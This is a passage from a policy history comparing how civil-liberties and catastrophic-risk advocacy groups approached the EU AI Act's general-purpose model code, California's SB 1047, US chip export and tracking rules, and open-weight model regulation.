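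The public record does not settle whether anyone made that bargain. The governments had their own reasons to want the exceptions and had unanimously adopted their negotiating position in December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2023), eleven months before the revolt over foundation models. They would probably have fought for the exceptions in any case. Such a bargain would not have set the two communities neatly against each other, because the rights groups also wanted binding rules for general-purpose models. But if there was a trade, the rights groups were the ones who lost by it.

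### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The dispute over the Code was about which systemic risks a developer must look for.

Both sides could use the legal definition of systemic risk to support their concerns. It ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which suggests dangers such as help with bioweapons. It also covers harm to fundamental rights, as well as to health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category, and the drafting of the Code supports this.

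The first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. Rights advocates explained in Tech Policy Press that the third draft, in March 2025, made the additional category optional. A developer would always have to assess whether its model could escape human control, but could decide whether to examine discrimination.

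The experts' main justification was that other rules deal with these harms better, including the EU's data protection law and the Act's own provisions for high-risk systems. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes and disputes this reasoning. The experts also wanted compliance to be easy for companies that already had safety frameworks.

In late March, about sixteen organisations and individual experts objected in a letter to the responsible commissioner (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). They pointed out that most company frameworks did not seriously address human rights, so copying them would repeat the omission. They argued that bias can come from how a developer trains a model, which a bank or employer that buys the finished product cannot change. Outside assessors would check only the risks that the developer had chosen. The signatories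 also wanted the Code to cover sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent.

The experts had a reasonable point that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. That is a better argument for dividing the work between developers and users than for exempting developers from their share.

The Future Society and Pour Demain, another group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, signed this letter alongside CDT's European office, ECNL and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19. The draft already made the first two groups' priorities compulsory, and they asked for the other community's risks to receive the same treatment. They gave up little by signing, since loss of control would have stayed on the list regardless. But a longer list of duties could have discouraged companies from signing the Code, so the two groups took a small risk with something they valued.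 The Future of Life Institute did not sign, but neither did EDRi or Access Now, so its absence proves little.

The final Code, published in July 2025, met the protesters partway. Four risks are always compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also list other possible systemic risks, taking fundamental rights into account, and then work out which ones their model poses, so they can no longer treat the subject as optional. A developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it cannot leave out bioweapons. Benifei told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that developers had obtained "important concessions". Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS, a human rights group that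 works with video, found the final text more balanced than the drafts but thought it still favoured the private sector.

### The digital omnibus

By then companies and some governments wanted to delay the Act. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), 43 organisations and nine individuals asked the Commission on 9 July not to postpone or reopen the Act. EDRi, ECNL, CDT Europe and the consumer organisation BEUC drafted the letter, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). The Future Society was the only catastrophic-risk group to sign.

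The Commission went ahead on 19 November with a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Shortly beforehand, a coalition that grew to 133 organisations had condemned the plans in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). Trade unions, environmental groups and the American EFF joined the digital-rights groups. The Future Society did not sign this time, and neither did the Future of Life Institute, Pour Demain or CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. In spring 2026 forty groups signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which asked lawmakers to reject the AI part of the package outright. No catastrophic-risk group signed that letter either. The signatories objected that the Commission had done no impact assessment, and that the changes would make it harder for equality and human rights bodies to obtain documents from companies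 and public agencies.

The catastrophic-risk groups that did not sign may simply not have been asked. The 133 organisations were also defending privacy laws that those groups do not work on. But self-interest could also explain the pattern, because the omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which matter most to rights groups, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

The rights groups won a partial concession. The Commission had wanted to let companies that judged their own systems not to be high-risk stay out of a public register, but the Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register, with less information required. The groups could not stop the delay to the duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 for some systems and in 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Negotiators struck a deal on 7 May 2026,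 and the AI part became law on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The lawmakers also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. By contrast,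 the form for rights assessments is still a draft, and nobody has to complete an assessment before December 2027. The timetable therefore favours the catastrophic-risk side, whether or not anyone intended it to.

People from both communities now help lead bodies created by the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe became co-chair of the Advisory Forum, through which outside groups and companies advise on the law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, chairs the panel of scientific experts. The leaders of the two bodies have begun discussing how they might work together.

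Civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers have continued to campaign mostly separately. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged European leaders to enforce the AI Act's frontier rules in full, including by imposing fines and removing models from the market. Uuk reports that the three groups also want the EU to be able to check developers' declarations about themselves independently, because the most demanding duties still depend on those declarations.

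## 2024: California's SB 1047

On 7 February 2024, two months after European negotiators settled the terms of the AI Act, California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced a bill on the same kind of models. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was meant mainly to prevent AI catastrophes, and one of its three official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Civil-liberties advocates had to decide whether to support, oppose or ignore a bill that others had written for reasons other than civil liberties.

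### What the bill required

Legislators amended the bill ten times before sending it to the governor, according to the history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The June version is the easiest to follow because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) goes through all of its parts.

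The bill applied only to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model then in existence, so the bill covered nothing already on the market. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result.

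Developers had to guard against "critical harms", of which there were four kinds:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony for a human
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

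Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. After release, the developer had to certify its compliance each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The June version also required a certificate from an accredited outside auditor, starting in 2028. The final bill replaced this requirement with yearly audits starting in 2026.

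The bill also required cloud companies to keep records on any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator of the cluster had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the machines for. It had to log the internet addresses and times of each access, keep its records for seven years and give them to the state on request. It also had to be able to switch the machines off. These requirements closely resembled the know-your-customer rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed in January.

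The state attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. In the final bill, civil penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model just over the threshold, those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million. If a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat, the attorney general could also ask a court for damages, a full shutdown or, in the June version, deletion of the model.

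The bill barred employers from retaliating against employees who reported violations to the attorney general. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) points out that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but said little about this provision.

### Why a safety bill included a public cluster

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill together with Encode Justice (now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action are bridging organisations. Economic Security California Action took part because it considered AI one of the most concentrated markets in America. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) quotes its argument that Amazon,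 Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. According to the group, they also owned businesses that supplied the AI sector or bought from it, so they could give their own affiliates better prices than an independent start-up could get.

The bill would have required cloud operators, and developers who sold access to covered models, to publish uniform prices and not discriminate between customers, though operators could still give discounts to universities and public bodies. It would also have required the state to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster with its own expert staff. Economic Security California Action (2024) said the cluster would serve researchers, academics and start-ups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest".

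The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave up very little by accepting these provisions. CalCompute's first purpose was research into the safe deployment of large models, which the fund already wanted. The sponsors could also cite the cluster in answering critics who expected regulation to help the biggest companies. The bill restrained the largest models while offering more people the means to build them, which is slightly odd, but CalCompute's users would presumably have faced the same duties as everyone else once they trained a covered model.

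Almost everyone liked CalCompute, the bill's proposed computing cluster. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised it while opposing the bill. The Future of Life Institute's only concern about it was a clause that let the state accept private donations, because the most likely donors were the companies that the bill regulated. EFF's letter made nearly the same point, asking California to fund the cluster fully so that it would not be beholden to the firms it was supposed to compete with. A shared dislike of concentrated power led a catastrophic-risk group and a civil-liberties group to the same demand, apparently without coordination. In June, the bill still allowed private donations. For CalCompute, the final bill only set up a consortium to develop a framework and left building the cluster for later.

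### EFF's letter

On 26 March 2024, EFF (2024) wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee to register a position of "support if amended". In Sacramento, this means that a group does not oppose a bill but will support it only if legislators change it. EFF asked them to keep only CalCompute and drop the rules for developers and cloud companies. Legislators never came close to doing that, but they did address several of EFF's more specific complaints.

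EFF feared that the rules were so confusing that only the richest corporations could comply. This was a fair criticism in March, when the bill also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so it could have applied to a small company with an efficient method. By June the $100 million threshold had removed most of this problem.

EFF also complained of vague definitions. A reportable incident included a model "engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but the bill didn't define "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". The June amendments deleted both phrases and limited incidents to events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. EFF had also asked who would decide which other threats were comparable in severity to the listed ones, and by what measure, but nobody answered, and the catch-all category for those threats stayed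 in the bill.

The objection to criminal penalties was weaker. Under the March version, a developer could avoid many of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capabilities. EFF read this as a criminal penalty for failing to predict the future. But perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified, and the March bill also excused good-faith errors that developers reported within 30 days. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the opponents' errors. Industry still relied heavily on the objection. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned of up to four years in prison and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. In June legislators removed the exemption and the prediction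 it required, but kept the perjury penalty for certificates of compliance. In August they removed the perjury penalty altogether, which fully met EFF's objection.

A deeper disagreement was over whether a developer can make a model safe at all. EFF quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that a phishing email is just an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. The example does not apply very well to SB 1047, which counted phishing only if it led to something like a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure. But the general point is a good one, and the Assembly committee faced a version of the same problem. It noted that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) can begin to change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4's original training reportedly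 used 13 trillion. Yet the bill made developers answer even for versions that other people had fine-tuned with almost a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that developers could do this. It let the Frontier Model Division adjust the limit from 2027 but left the developer's basic responsibility in place.

EFF won no concessions on privacy. It had objected to the collection of customers' personal information, the seven-year retention period and the unclear terms on which officials could demand the records. The June version described the cloud companies' duties in more detail but still required them to keep the records for seven years and hand them over on request, as did the final bill. Legislators scrapped the Frontier Model Division in August, which left one fewer agency that could request the records, but the attorney general still could, and the bill did not require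 a court order.

EFF's argument about shutdowns was somewhat stronger. It worried that officials could force a cloud company to shut down a model that people were using legally. The bill already required the attorney general to seek a shutdown order in court and show harm or an imminent threat, which was a real safeguard. The June amendments limited developers' shutdown duty to the copies they controlled. They did not specify when a cloud company should use its own shutdown switch, or what it should do if an official informally asked it to.

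EFF also asked for a permanent way for the public to comment, to guard against industry capture. Legislators created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division, with seats for academia, the open-source community and the AI industry. They reserved none for privacy or consumer groups, so the board at best partly met EFF's request.

No amendment could fix EFF's last complaint, which was that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". The same session provides some evidence on this. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had a bill against discrimination by automated systems in housing, finance, insurance and health care. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, and she withdrew it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The legislature passed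 SB 1047 within days of the withdrawal.

There is little evidence that SB 1047 crowded out the discrimination bill. An earlier version of the discrimination bill had stalled in an appropriations committee in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against the 2024 version, which is enough to explain why it was narrow. Bauer-Kahan herself chaired the Assembly privacy committee that strengthened SB 1047 in June, and evidently did not think she had to choose between the two bills. The legislature also sent the governor 38 AI bills that year. If SB 1047 diverted anything from present harms, it was more likely press coverage and lobbyists' time than votes.

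### Who joined and who stayed out

California's legislative committees publish lists of the organisations that take a position on a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April list for SB 1047 did not include EFF, the ACLU, EPIC or CDT. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed EFF under "support if amended", together with Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. The ACLU, EPIC and CDT were not on that list either. EFF does not seem to have moved to full support or to opposition after that.

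Their silence is hard to interpret, because these groups have limited staff and dozens of AI bills to follow, and SB 1047 would not have changed how a police department or a landlord uses AI. No major civil-liberties organisation took even the first step of endorsing the bill, although EFF explained what would change its mind.

The June list has 39 supporters, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. The others were mainly Economic Security California Action, the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation and the progressive campaign group Indivisible. A district council of the Iron Workers had been on the April list. No privacy group or well-known consumer group gave unconditional support. The 19 outright opponents in June were all companies or business groups, among them Allied Managed Care,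 the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

Support from unions and women's groups grew over the summer. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reported that the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her wrote to the governor in September. The sponsors' list of supporters, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, also includes the grocery workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions, ParentsTogether, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 180 artists, but no civil-liberties organisation. The sponsors had deliberately made the coalition easy to join. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that supporters did not have to believe in "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone" scenarios,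 because AI could also help hackers take down critical infrastructure.

Opposition to SB 1047 grew faster than support. By the end of August, more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress.

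Some critics had no obvious commercial motive. Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem, a year after the president of its foundation had backed binding rules for general-purpose AI in Europe. The two positions are compatible because the European campaign sought duties for developers in general, while SB 1047 held developers responsible for what others did with a model after its release, a much heavier burden for anyone who publishes open weights.

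### The August amendments, the votes and the veto

Wiener accepted another round of changes in August, largely in response to industry. The amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil penalties and removed the Frontier Model Division, leaving a board with narrower powers. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, to prevent critical harms, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could no longer seek the large penalties unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

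Wiener lost some goodwill elsewhere because of the changes. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had at first welcomed the bill as a fair-minded effort. It had also wanted rules on training data from the start.

The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine even though it had been weakened since May, which suggests that the summer's lobbying had more effect than the concessions.

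Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state should leave the matter to Washington. His main objections were to the bill's method. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

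These objections are in tension. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should be broader, but Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That slightly understates the bill's requirements, since it also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it describes the August text more accurately than Newsom's phrase "stringent standards" did.

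Newsom's second objection used the civil-liberties approach to AI law as an argument against a catastrophic-risk bill. Civil-liberties advocates want AI law to focus on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data, and the EU's rules for high-risk uses follow the same logic. Newsom did not mention EFF's actual complaints, such as the one about customer records. The veto also did not give rights groups a broad law on automated decisions, because Bauer-Kahan's bill had died a month earlier. Newsom did point to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, on what he called "specific, known risks".

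### What each side learned

The campaign showed catastrophic-risk groups that they could win large majorities in a state legislature with allies who had never worked on extinction. Unions and economic-power groups were easier to recruit than privacy lawyers, and the sponsors had something to offer them. In an ordinary and fairly solid legislative bargain, Economic Security California Action got CalCompute and the pricing rules in return for its public support and its work. The three sponsors stayed together after the veto, saying in a joint response, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that they would keep working on AI safety legislation.

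They made no publicly known offer of such a bargain to EFF. The obvious one was to drop the customer-records requirement, which was a small part of the bill and overlapped with a rule the Commerce Department was already considering. That might not have been enough, given how much else EFF disliked, but they could have found out while giving up little.

Civil-liberties advocates had reason to be disappointed with conditional support as a tactic. Legislators fixed the problems that EFF, industry and open-source developers had all objected to, such as perjury and the scope of shutdowns, but left the privacy problem alone. There is no sign that EFF's letter, rather than the companies' lobbying, persuaded them. A group outside a bill's coalition can be right about the bill's flaws, but it has to rely on someone more powerful objecting to the same ones. In 2025, Wiener introduced a successor bill,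 SB 53, which kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but left out the customer records requirement.

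## 2022 to 2026: controls on chips, cloud customers and model weights

The customer records that Wiener left out of SB 53 were one small part of compute governance, which had interested catastrophic-risk researchers well before California took it up. By then the federal government had also begun to practise it for its own reasons, chiefly rivalry with China. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gradually expanded its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can obtain, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

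### Why regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons to regulate AI through its hardware. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. A government can keep chips from someone far more easily than it can stop them copying data, algorithms or a trained model. Computing power is simple to measure and report. And a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the supply of the lithography machines needed to make chips.

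A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful systems, to steer computing power towards uses it favours, and to enforce limits. It could also leave almost everyone else alone, because data-centre AI chips made up, by the paper's estimate, less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

The paper's contributors, who included staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagreed about which of these measures were desirable, if any. They warned that records of computing use could threaten personal privacy and attract thieves, and that centralised control over computing could entrench inequality or help those in power to suppress dissent. Civil-liberties lawyers share many of these concerns, but the two communities disagree mainly about whether safeguards would prevent these harms.

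### Export controls and cloud customers

Under an ordinary export control, a seller applies to BIS for a licence and states which chips it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. Nearly all the names in the application belong to companies, so the loss of privacy is small.

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one through a cloud provider in Malaysia. BIS issued a rule on 19 November 2026 to close this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

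An operator can hardly know whether it has crossed the rule's threshold without finding out who owns the businesses that rent from it, although the rule doesn't require cloud companies to identify all their customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer checks. The rule took effect before the public could comment, and comments stay open until 19 January 2027. Sastry and colleagues had recommended public comment as one of the safeguards for any control on computing. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

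The know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have gathered far more personal information. It would have required identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers and of their foreign resellers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would also have had to report any foreign customer it knew was highly likely to train a large AI model covered by the rule. The proposal left the technical definition of a "large" model to the Secretary of Commerce, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes, and that definition could have covered every sufficiently large model.

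The proposal's identity checks covered ordinary storage and networking as well as AI chips, mostly because it combined two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, targeted foreign hackers, who might rent any kind of server. The second was President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department had not published a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order.

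### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, targets chip smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where advanced chips end up after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, known as pings.

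A ping can show which chip answered and roughly where it is without revealing who is using it or what for. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers in known places can narrow this down. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore.

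Nvidia's own system, the free Fleet Intelligence software, collects more data. It uses server telemetry (operating data from the machines) as well as signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date. Nvidia would hold information that US officials could use in audits, and customers who rent the machines would have to ask their provider what that information includes.

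Catastrophic-risk researchers have also considered chips that limit their own use. Sastry and colleagues discuss three main designs:

- Physical limits on how chips connect to one another could prevent large numbers of them from working together on one training run. This needs no records at all.
- Remote enforcement would let an authority disable chips or restrict what they do, so it needs a channel through which someone can send commands.
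- Multiparty control would block a risky training run unless several parties approved it. Those parties would have to know something about the run.

According to the paper, some of its proposals still needed fundamental research, and no chip bill now before Congress is known to mandate a shutdown switch. But the *Chip Security Act* (2025) calls for standards on "chip security mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover more than location verification.

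The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Act, mostly on the grounds that it would help American companies export more chips and keep the country ahead. It also says that pings protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". The conservative Heritage Foundation published Dorsey's case for the bill, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also supports it. With support from China hawks, a catastrophic-risk group has little need to bargain with the ACLU or EFF. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raised the most relevant objection, that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them.

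The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, shortly before Nvidia's chief executive admitted to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make such chips. As of 5 December, none of the three bills is law.

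Enforcement doesn't always require monitoring. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers for credible information about smuggling, so investigators would start with a suspect instead of a database. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), and it then needed House approval.

### Two customers

Suppose a small foreign research group rents eight H100s for 30 days, and a large foreign company rents enough of them to train a frontier model in 90 days, using 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at peak, achieves 30 percent of that in practice, and costs about $5.60 an hour.

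| | Small group | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | about 43,000 |
| Rental period | 30 days | 90 days |
| Cost | about $32,000 | about $520 million |
| Operations | about 6 × 10^21 | 10^26 |
| Identity check under the 2024 proposal | yes | yes |
| Report on the training run under the 2024 proposal | unlikely | likely |
| Above the 2026 threshold, if the customer is Chinese | no, about 1 percent of it | yes, about 57 times over |

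(Sastry and colleagues put the price of a 10^26 run at "no less than \$100 million". On their own assumptions, that is roughly the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's, a fifth as large.)

The small group would need more than 1,300 years to reach 10^26 operations, so recording its passport details and payments does nothing to prevent a dangerous training run. The frontier developer is a company with half a billion dollars to spend, so asking for its name is a minor intrusion, and the cloud provider surely knows it already.

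### Which safeguards work

High thresholds best answer the complaint about bulk records on lawful users, provided the law applies them to everything it collects. Sastry and colleagues argued that identity checks on direct buyers of very large amounts of AI computing would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. They were right about that design, but the Commerce Department's proposal would also have required identification from a customer using eight chips. A safety rule could drop checks on such small customers and be very little less effective.

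Thresholds protect much less against function creep, the tendency of a system built for one purpose to acquire others. Developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through, and regulators have a sound reason to lower it. Biden's order already set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences. On the assumptions above, a laboratory could reach that with about 130 chips in a month, for roughly half a million dollars, so a rule at that level affects universities. A statute that fixes what officials may collect and what they may use it for would protect better, because an agency could not change it alone.

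Privacy-preserving verification works well for location, since a ping can show that a chip is outside China while disclosing almost nothing else. Checking what a chip is computing is much harder. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would tell a regulator only whether a training run complied with the rules, but they add the condition "if feasible and secure". Until someone builds it, legislators shouldn't accept it as an answer to objections about monitoring. Even location checks could be extended to machines inside the United States, which would require only a policy decision if manufacturers build the feature into every chip.

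Requiring court orders addresses the fear that officials will read customer files at will. It would also address much of CDT's 2024 complaint that the reporting duties bypassed the Stored Communications Act, and EFF's objection that California's rule was unclear about the terms for handing over records. Catastrophic-risk groups would give up little by accepting this requirement, because an investigator with evidence of a dangerous training run should be able to persuade a judge.

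Requiring a court order for remote shutdown would restrain officials who obey the law, but it would not stop a hacker who gained control of the command channel. A data centre's operator can already turn off its own machines, and a judge can order it to do so. A switch built into the chips would work faster and reach more machines, which might matter in an emergency, but a single stolen key could then disable hardware in many countries. On present evidence, the extra risk looks too high to justify such a switch.

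Independent custody, in which a body outside the government holds the records and releases them only on set conditions, makes casual searches harder. But the store of personal data still exists, so the danger that the Global Network Initiative described in 2024 remains. Collecting less data and deleting it sooner would protect people more.

No safeguard removes the objection to a state veto over research, because these measures exist to make it possible to stop a training run. Multiparty control divides the veto among several holders, any of whom might misuse it, and a high threshold only limits the number of researchers who face it. Sastry and colleagues accept that prior restraint of this kind needs special justification and would reserve it for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. People who think such harms are likely will find that reasonable, but those who doubt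 it will still object to an official having the power to forbid an experiment.

### Open weights

All of these controls depend on someone being able to monitor a factory, a border, a cloud company or a data centre. The use of open weights can't be monitored this way, because a person who downloads a model can run it on private hardware. The two communities have disagreed most sharply over open weights, since openness is itself a way to limit concentrated power.

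Biden's 2023 order also led the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to consult the public on open models. On 25 March 2024, 47 organisations and academics sent the department a letter drafted by Mozilla and CDT, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. It asked for "great caution" about regulating the publication of models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. It also asked for agencies concerned with competition, civil rights and science to review the matter, "not just the agencies that oversee national security", according to press coverage reproduced by the R Street Institute, a signatory. The other signatories included EFF, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, and Chamber of Progress, the trade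 group that fought SB 1047.

At least one of these groups still wanted open models to be regulated. The Open Technology Institute (2024), which also signed the letter, told NTIA that both open and closed models needed rules on transparency and accountability. It valued open models partly because they gave communities more control and improved public accountability. If only a few companies hold the best models, outsiders need those companies' permission to inspect them.

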